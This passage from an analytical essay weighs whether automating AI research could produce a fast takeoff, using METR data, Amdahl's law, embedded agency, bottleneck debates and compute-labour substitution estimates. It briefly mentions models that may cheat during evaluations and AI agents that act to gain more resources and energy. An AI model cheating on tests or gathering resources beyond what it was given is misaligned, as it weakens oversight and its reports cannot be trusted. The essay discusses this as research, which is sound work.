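The gap exists partly because METR times outsiders. An expert who knows a system may finish a job up to ten times as fast, so 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's work might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The slow growth is a more serious challenge to a fast takeoff, but the data cover only a few months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder requests as it improves.

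*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one judgement task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

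Designing tests is part of AI research, so this is evidence that P1 doesn't hold today. It is also relevant to P4, because a system that can't design a good test will have trouble checking its successor. But some abilities kept improving exponentially in the same update, and a score of zero on one kind of task doesn't indicate how soon the first success will come.

### Studies of AI-assisted work

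In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. METR's follow-up gave no reliable estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either declined to take part or withheld tasks. Still, the developers' misjudgment in the first trial is a good reason to distrust productivity figures based on people's impressions.

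More recent studies find large gains in the amount of code. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) report 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo, stayed flat. This mildly supports P4, since a large increase in careless code should have raised the rate. But a flat rate on twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts, and developers revert only the errors they notice.

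Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Some of the extra code may never reach users, and some may wait for people to test it and decide what to do with it.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents whole research projects based on questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit the pattern in METR's update, where AI is much better at carrying out research than at judging which results are worth having.

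AI also removes errors, which the objection from bugs tends to leave out. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on repairing real faults in Python software. In July 2026, AI rewrote Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, in a new form. This kind of rewrite, called a port, is unusually easy to check because the new version should do what the old one did. AI can also write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a simple checker rejects any invalid step. In these cases AI can produce a lot of reliable work even if many of its attempts are wrong. Large parts of AI development are similarly easy to check, including writing faster kernels and rewriting data software, but choosing what to study isn't.

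### Amdahl's law and the time for review

If AI writes code faster than people can review it, review becomes the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the size of the effect. If a share f of the work becomes n times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a project takes 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of review and decisions, AI that writes code 50 times as fast would cut the coding to 1.2 hours. The project would still take 41.2 hours, so it would be only 2.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. This is the same limit as Tadepalli's ceiling when one research task can't replace another at all.

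The gain could be smaller still if AI's code needs more review. If review takes 80 hours instead of 40, the project takes 81.2 hours and is only 1.2 times as fast. Retries also add review time. In the earlier example of a 160-hour project, the AI made 20 attempts at 16-hour parts. If a person needed 3.2 hours to check each attempt, a fifth of the part's length, the checks alone would take 64 hours. The AI could then make the project at most 2.5 times as fast, however quickly it worked.

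The law's effect is visible in METR's own evaluations. The roughly 1,000 runs needed to test a model should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

However, the law holds the unautomated share fixed. If AI also does the 40 hours of review and decisions ten times as fast, the project takes 5.2 hours, which is 19 times as fast. If people still do half of that work, the project takes 23.2 hours, which is only about four times as fast. The forecast therefore depends much more on how much of the review people still do than on how fast AI can code.

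### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these points in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. He accepts that AI is already improving AI development and expects coding and basic model research to become automated. But he predicts, for three reasons, that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, with no fast takeoff.

Lambert's strongest reason is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs, caused excitement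 during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. METR's failed test designs and the rejected papers support his view of current AI. The AutoML comparison is weaker, because those methods searched through options that people had defined, while today's agents can also write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result.

Lambert's next reason is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Many researchers benefit from directing three or four agents, but few could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. If 90% of a project can run in parallel, 10 agents speed it up 5.3 times, 100 speed it up 9.2 times, and 10,000 speed it up just under 10 times.

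Duplicated work lowers λ in the growth equation. The historical estimates of r already include duplication among human researchers, so Lambert's argument lowers r only if copies of an AI duplicate more of one another's work than people do. That is plausible, and it could stop the acceleration if the feedback loop is weak. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.7 would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.84, which ends the acceleration, but it would lower an r of 3 only to 2.1, and progress would still accelerate.

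Lambert also argues that people will keep control of the budget. An AI may run small experiments by itself, but no company is likely to let it use billions of dollars of computing power unsupervised. Lambert doesn't think this adds much friction on its own. Budget control delays large training runs more than the many small changes that make up most research.

These reasons don't show that progress must be linear. Friction, like losses from bugs, stops acceleration only if it grows as AI improves. The main reply to Lambert is therefore that if better models are also better at reviewing work and managing other agents, humans will do a smaller share of the work, which reduces friction.

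AI has already taken over some of this work. METR uses language models to flag runs that may involve cheating, and people then check those runs and make the final decision. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that people at Anthropic were still in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

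Lambert is probably right about AI in 2026, but his conclusion holds only if people remain a bottleneck. A tenfold speedup, enough for a fast takeoff, would cut the 100-hour project to 10 hours. Coding would take 1.2 of those hours. People could still do about 9 of the original 40 hours of review and decisions at their present speed, if AI did the other 31 almost instantly. They would probably spend those 9 hours on the judgements that AI currently makes worst, such as which question to pursue and whether a surprising result is real.

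## What it means for an agent to be part of its environment

Even if AI took over the judgements that people still make in AI research, it would need chips to run on, facts to learn from and ways to test its ideas. The objection from the environment is that these needs keep progress slow, so P5 is false. Its defenders often start from the undisputed premise that every mind depends on a world and conclude that no mind can improve quickly. Whether that follows depends on what the mind needs and how long it has to wait for it.

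### Agents outside and inside their world

Much of the theory of AI describes an agent that stands outside its world. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI repeatedly sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest value of:

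Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total future reward if q is the environment)

The sum covers all programs that fit the past and assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions in the same way. No real computer can do this calculation.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she wants to change. She is an embedded agent, so she has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, and she is smaller than her world. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and she can reason about and improve herself.

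### What changes for self-improvement

AIXI can't change itself, because it isn't part of the world it acts on. An embedded agent can improve itself because it is made of parts that its actions can change. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires an agent to be part of its environment. The objection treats this as an obstacle, and it does have drawbacks.

An agent can't hold a full model of a world that contains it. A complete record of a computer's memory, for example, would fill that memory. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent has to use simplified models, and some of them will be wrong in ways it can't foresee, so thought alone can't replace tests. Simplified models are often good enough, though. Engineers build bridges without tracking every atom, and an AI can store its own source code in a tiny part of its memory.

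Reasoning also uses physical resources. Suppose an AI uses a fifth of its chips for a month to look for a better algorithm and finds one that makes all its later work 5% faster. The search takes up a fifth of a month's work, which the AI needs four months to make up at the faster speed. If something better replaces the algorithm after two months, the search was a net loss. AIXI never has to decide whether such a search is worthwhile, because its reasoning uses no resources.

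Finally, other things in the world can damage or alter the agent. Besides the chip faults that can undermine a proof, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions spying and manipulation. Backups and repeated calculations deal with most accidental faults with modest overhead, so this vulnerability probably matters more for safety than for the speed of takeoff.

Embedded agency raises deeper puzzles about how an agent should reason, including the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent has to choose between $5 and $10 and can prove what it will do. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that the $10 is worthless. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that searches for such proofs can end up taking the $5 for this reason. They use the example to show that nobody has a good theory of such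 choices, not to predict that intelligent machines will get stuck like this. People are also embedded agents, and they take the $10 without having such a theory.

### Three kinds of dependence

An AI needs resources from the world for three purposes, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists as "observing, acting, and computing". The objection treats these resources as one, but each kind can be quick or slow to get.

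| What the AI depends on | What it is for | A quick case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing | Renting idle chips | Building a chip factory |
| Observation | Learning facts that it can't work out | Reading a published paper | Following patients for ten years |
| Action and experiment | Testing ideas and making things | Running a short program | Growing cells |

Most experiments in AI research are computations, so running them mainly requires hardware. A biologist with unlimited hardware would still have to wait for living things to grow.

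### Is intelligence tied to its situation?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for machine learning, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, a culture and a set of tools. His argument is mostly about observation, because he holds that a mind can't become intelligent without the right experience. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and said that children who grow up without human company can't acquire language later. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

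Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and most of those worlds have no patterns to learn. In ours, a simple general method can learn a lot from little data. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is:

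(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts at 50% and gives about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. It would have adapted just as well to a coin biased the other way.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a mind may need some experience without needing much. If an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, that would hardly slow it down. He adds that chimpanzees depend on their situation too, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. These replies refute the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but they don't show that an AI will get the experience it needs quickly. How long that takes varies from one field to another.

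Chollet gives a better version of his argument in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, a clip from an interview. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This applies to all three kinds of dependence and is the same effect as in Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky answers a similar passage in the essay by saying that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when some input ran short. That is good evidence that bottlenecks rarely stop growth for good, but poor evidence about a takeoff in months, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

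### Knowledge spread across an economy

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one small project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson argues that capability lies in the tools and knowledge of a whole economy. His argument is mostly about action, because making almost anything takes other people's products, but it is also about observation, because other people have already learned most of what a project needs to know. He thinks futurists tend to imagine technologies that are far more self-sufficient than real ones.

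Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Yet these tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this is because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He says the same of minds, which he compares to cities. New York works well because people got many details right, and no single theory would let someone design a vastly better city all at once.

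In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. Engelbart's team tried to increase its techne while its members' intelligence stayed the same. An AI that works at a modern AI company starts with much of the world's techne, including published research and an enormous amount of software. It doesn't have to rebuild the economy, but it may still need the economy for what it does next.

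Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned, so each system's improvements would stay with it. This part of his case is weaker now, because developers build on one another's published methods and released models, and they can train one model on text that another has written. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and replies, has a stronger answer to the comparison with cities. An AI doesn't need one great insight if it can make thousands of small improvements quickly, with many copies working at once. This answer works for insights that come from thinking or from running programs, but not for those that emerge only after people have used a product for months.

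Hanson's argument is also less about speed than it seems. Yudkowsky noted that most critics dispute that a takeoff would be fast, whereas Hanson disputed that it would be local, meaning confined to one project. If a thousand companies traded AI tools and sped up together, Hanson could be right about the economy and the takeoff could still be fast. His argument implies a slower takeoff mainly where the rest of the economy can't keep up, as in manufacturing. Even Yudkowsky thought factories would probably automate step by step, as DNA sequencing had, rather than jump suddenly to full automation.

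### Is prediction limited by data?

The information scientist Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to derive a limit from what it takes to predict well. He models an intelligent system as one that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the system gives a hypothesis H before it sees the data D, and P(H|D) is the probability it gives afterwards. Benthall finds four ways to predict better and argues that self-modification soon reaches a limit in three of them. The last column gives reasons for doubting that it reaches the limit soon.

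| Factor | Limit according to Benthall | What an AI could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | The approximations that real systems use |
| Speed | The maximum speed of the hardware | Any algorithm that falls short of that speed |
| Prior | No agent can improve its prior by thought alone | Starting assumptions for a successor, learned from old data |
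| Data | None, but the environment determines how hard it is to get | The use of existing records |

The argument therefore concerns hardware and observation. The part about data is sound but limited. If two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely and fit all existing data equally well, more thinking about those data will not move the probability of either from 50%. If an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under A and 10% under B, one positive result raises the probability of A to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

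But intelligence can reduce the amount of data needed. A less capable researcher might choose an experiment with a 60% chance of a positive result if A is true and a 40% chance if B is true, and would need eleven positive results in a row to become equally confident. Choosing the better experiment reduces that number to two, but no choice of experiment can reduce it to zero.

Commenters on *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the forum post in which Benthall announced his paper, object that he shows only that self-improvement must stop somewhere. If the limit is far above human ability, we can infer little from it about how fast AI will improve near the human level. One commenter points out that mould growing in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both level off eventually. Another observes that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time, so it might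 not need new data for a while.

Benthall also argues that if the difficulty of improvement rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year instead of exponentially. If his "intelligence" is the same thing as algorithmic efficiency, this matches the earlier growth equation with λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is 0.5, below all the central estimates in the earlier table. He gives no measurements to support such a low value, and he says his case is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

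### Software and the machine that runs it

The most abstract argument, from Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), is that software has no behaviour apart from the hardware that interprets it. Bennett writes an AI's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it and f₃ is the part of the world where it succeeds or fails. The same code may behave differently on another machine, so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone has no objective meaning. He calls the belief in a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's idea that mind and body are separate substances.

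AIXI weights programs by their length, which depends on the language they are written in, so its weights depend on which machine runs them. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, where it adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it matters much more once the agent acts. Suppose the shortest program on some machine describes a world that punishes every action except doing nothing. AIXI may then do nothing forever and never gather the evidence that would correct its mistake. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a chosen machine.

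This is a good reason to distrust proofs that some program would be the most intelligent possible in every setting, but it has little bearing on how fast AI can improve. Developers test software on real chips and real tasks, so they measure all of f₃(f₂(f₁)) at once. A software intelligence explosion would keep f₂ fixed and improve f₁, and Bennett's argument doesn't limit how quickly that can happen. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses the same notation to point out that changing f₂ or f₃ also changes the behaviour. An AI that helps to design better chips would change f₂. Bennett concludes that AI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, though an upper limit on intelligence doesn't determine how soon AI reaches it.

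### A library, a board game and a dish of cells

Dependence on the environment limits what even a brilliant mind can find out. With a library but no laboratory, it could prove theorems, notice that two published results conflict and find patterns in old data. But it couldn't find out whether a new compound is toxic unless the answer could be worked out from what's in the library.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines a similar case, except that the researchers also have computers. These AI researchers think a thousand times as fast but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might speed up fiftyfold, which would fit five years of progress into about five weeks. He also guesses that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up research by at most a factor of five, so in 2017 he evidently considered thinking the scarcer input. Thinking may no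 longer be scarcer now that experiments take up so much of a developer's computing power.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is at the other extreme. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used this method to go from no knowledge of Go strategy to far above human level in three days. A million one-hour games, played one after another on a real board, would take 114 years. A computer can play them quickly and in parallel because the rules of Go are short and complete, so it can simulate the whole environment without error. Such a program can replace observation and experiment with computation, so it depends on the physical world only for its hardware.

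Yudkowsky asks why an AI couldn't surpass human science in the same way. In most of science it couldn't, because no exact simulator exists. AI research is an intermediate case. A training run is a computation, so an AI can test a new method without a laboratory. But exactly simulating a large run takes as much computation as the run itself, and a small run only approximates a large one.

A drug researcher may have to wait for cells to grow. Suppose the cells double once a day and each experiment needs about a thousand times as many as she starts with. Each experiment then takes ten days, whether a human or an AI runs it. If she has to make ten choices between two treatments, one after another, the project takes 100 days. An AI with a large laboratory could grow a separate dish for each of the 1,024 possible combinations and finish in ten days. The extra equipment removes most of the waiting,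 but nothing in this example shortens the ten days the cells need to grow.

This also weakens a common reply to critics who say that learning takes time. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argues that a machine needs training in each field, and answers that billions of copies could learn at once and share their results. Copies help when there are many separate things to learn, but not when one result has to come in before anyone knows what to try next. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while drug development sped up much less.

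### Getting more from the environment

An agent that depends on its environment can also use it to grow. Unlike AIXI, which is outside its world and can't buy itself another computer, an embedded agent can acquire machines, collect data and get people or other AI systems to help. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that agents that take their resource limits into account will act to increase their resources. Similarly, a commenter on *Don’t Fear the Reaper* suggests that an AI as smart as a thousand John von Neumanns could probably work out how to get more energy.

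AI companies already acquire resources on behalf of their models. A better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on more chips, staff and data to help make the next model. A more capable AI might manage these purchases better or negotiate for supplies that its developer had overlooked.

However, this reply to the objection has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's point about the economy. How long it takes to acquire something depends on whether it already exists. An AI with money could rent spare chips within minutes and hire a laboratory within days or weeks. If every suitable chip is in use, it can outbid other buyers, but the world's supply grows only as fast as factories can make more. Intelligence is most useful for finding idle resources, which eventually run out.

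### When an input sets the pace

Dependence on its environment limits how fast an AI can progress only if the AI needs an input that is both slow to arrive and hard to replace. An AI can't run without electricity, but a working data centre receives it continuously, so this causes no delay until the AI needs more than the supply can provide. Human experts are slow to write practice problems, but in parts of mathematics a program can generate and check problems instead. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that data shortages in general would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

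A slow input that the AI can't replace sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time for one trip around the feedback loop, and finds that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The growth equation used earlier has no such delay, so its doubling times can shrink to days and then to seconds.

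A delay can matter a lot well before that point. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, five years of progress is a 243-fold gain. Suppose AI has to achieve this in six months and each round of improvement takes at least ten weeks. Then there is time for only two full rounds, and each would have to raise efficiency almost sixteenfold. If a round takes one week, there is time for 26, and a gain of 24% per round is enough. During a long wait, AI can also keep improving the tools around a fixed model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

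## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed

In AI research, computing power for experiments is the input most likely to determine how long each round takes. If labour can't replace it, P5 fails at the point closest to the feedback loop.

### Why researchers can't skip the experiments

No theory predicts how well a model will perform from the code that trains it, so researchers have to try each change. They also have to test changes together, because separate tests don't reliably predict the combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training compute several well-known improvements save. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, almost three times the 7.9-fold gain measured in a model with all the improvements.

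Small tests can also mislead. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of large training runs in 2017. Someone who tested only tiny models would have underestimated the transformer's advantage. Some methods may also make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers who ran only small tests would reject them.

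Results from small models can be wrong for large ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the rule gave too little to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. At those sizes, the original and corrected rules work about equally well, so more experiments there wouldn't have exposed the problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023, following the original rule would waste nearly three-quarters of the computation.

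### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies spend far more on exploration than on the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
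|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 90% or so of OpenAI's budget paid for experiments, but also for producing artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share of money also differs from the share of calculations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, for instance when a job fails. Epoch AI estimated the OpenAI figure from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

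The amounts have grown quickly since then, and the shares may have changed too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

A company that spends nine times as much on exploration as on final runs evidently thinks the exploration is necessary. Some people who expect a fast takeoff also think experiments will need a lot of computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers. However, with so much compute going to experiments, an AI could save a lot by choosing them better.

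### How long a training run takes

Large training runs take months. Epoch AI estimates that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. A six-month takeoff would leave time for at most two such runs.

Davidson suggested a way around this in his 2023 talk. If new methods made training 10,000 times as efficient, a developer could train the next model for one month instead of three. The shorter run would use a third of the computation but still bring a gain of about 3,300-fold, two months earlier.

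The same reasoning gives a best length for a run. A run of length d that has to finish on a certain date must start d earlier, using the methods known at that time. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to:

d × e^(−g×d)

The best length for a training run is d = 1/g, where g is the exponential growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, the best length is about 11 months, although hardware growth and pressure from competitors make real runs shorter. If efficiency grows ten times as fast, the best length is 33 days. The shorter run uses a tenth of the computation, and efficiency growth would take about two years to make up the difference at the old pace but only two and a half months at the new one. In this simple model, long training runs therefore delay a fast takeoff by a few months once, not in every round.

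Many improvements don't require training a new model. Davidson points out that developers can give a finished model better tools, write better instructions for it or store its weights with less precision. Further training on a narrow task often takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

### How far labour can replace computing power

Shorter runs still use chips, and the number of experiments a developer can afford may limit progress more than the length of each one. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

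F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI. F is the resulting research effort, which replaces R in the earlier growth equation. The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ is the same elasticity as in Tadepalli's model, here between compute and labour.

Suppose the two weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and research labour then grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort becomes 2/(1/1 + 1/1,000), or just under 2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

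| σ | Effort with twice the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Fitting five years of progress into six months takes a tenfold speedup. With equal weights, no crowding among researchers and a fixed supply of chips, even unlimited AI researchers could not produce a fast takeoff of this size unless σ is above about 0.77.

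A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion on fixed chips requires in each case. In terms of r, the returns to research, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the model without a compute bottleneck.
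- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × r must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which suggests the middle case, with a γ of two-thirds. In that case r must exceed 3, so r divided by 3 must exceed 1. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, which gives 0.63, and their other central estimates also give values below 1.

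They also estimate r a second way, from OpenAI's own inputs. In logarithmic terms, its compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1. Weighting compute by two-thirds gives total input growth of 1.15 and an r of about 0.96, or 0.32 after the correction. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Those outside inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so leaving them out probably makes this estimate of r too low.

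### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of compute used for research.

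Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. One that can't will hardly change the mix. For a company that minimises its costs:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. When the relative price of labour doubled, compute per employee rose sixfold, so compute and labour seem to substitute easily for each other.

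Whitfill and Wu then considered that useful experiments may have to grow as models do. They replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

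The estimates differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Experiments rose in price because training runs were growing so quickly. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computation, which is what buyers do when an input gets cheaper and is a good replacement for the other one. But when the price is measured per frontier experiment, that growing share went to the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests the companies couldn't replace it with researchers.

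Neither estimate is solid. The table shows what happened when Whitfill and Wu varied their approach.

| Version of the analysis | σ, with raw compute | σ, with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. The difference matters in the long run, because progress on fixed chips eventually slows if the value is below 1. It matters much less for a takeoff in months, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is still more than 300-fold.

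The second estimate has a worse problem because the four companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The equation also has training compute on both sides, so accounting for 98% of the variation is weak evidence for it. Denain and Wu's later figures imply a very different split at OpenAI, with nine times as much spending on everything else as on final runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

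Whitfill and Wu do show that the disagreement over σ is about how large experiments must be. There is reason to expect a high σ if small experiments are good enough, and one near zero if experiments must keep up with the frontier.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Critics of a software intelligence explosion often take their value of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights limits the speedup to about fivefold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that the data behind such estimates usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. This is a serious weakness. In the table of values for σ, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46%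 at σ = 2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, research effort is 133 times as high at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5.

Factories also take years to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks. The industrial figures also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of having better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. The sample is small, but if that guess is roughly right, a ceiling of five on the effect of unlimited superhuman labour is too low.

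In his 2023 talk, Davidson listed ways in which plentiful labour could make experiments go further:

- An AI could check the code before an experiment starts. Subtle bugs ruin some experiments today, so better debugging would save compute as well as reduce errors.
- It could watch each run and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.
- It could spend weeks analysing a result and comparing it with every other result the company has.
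- It could plan all the company's experiments together, so that separate teams don't investigate overlapping questions.

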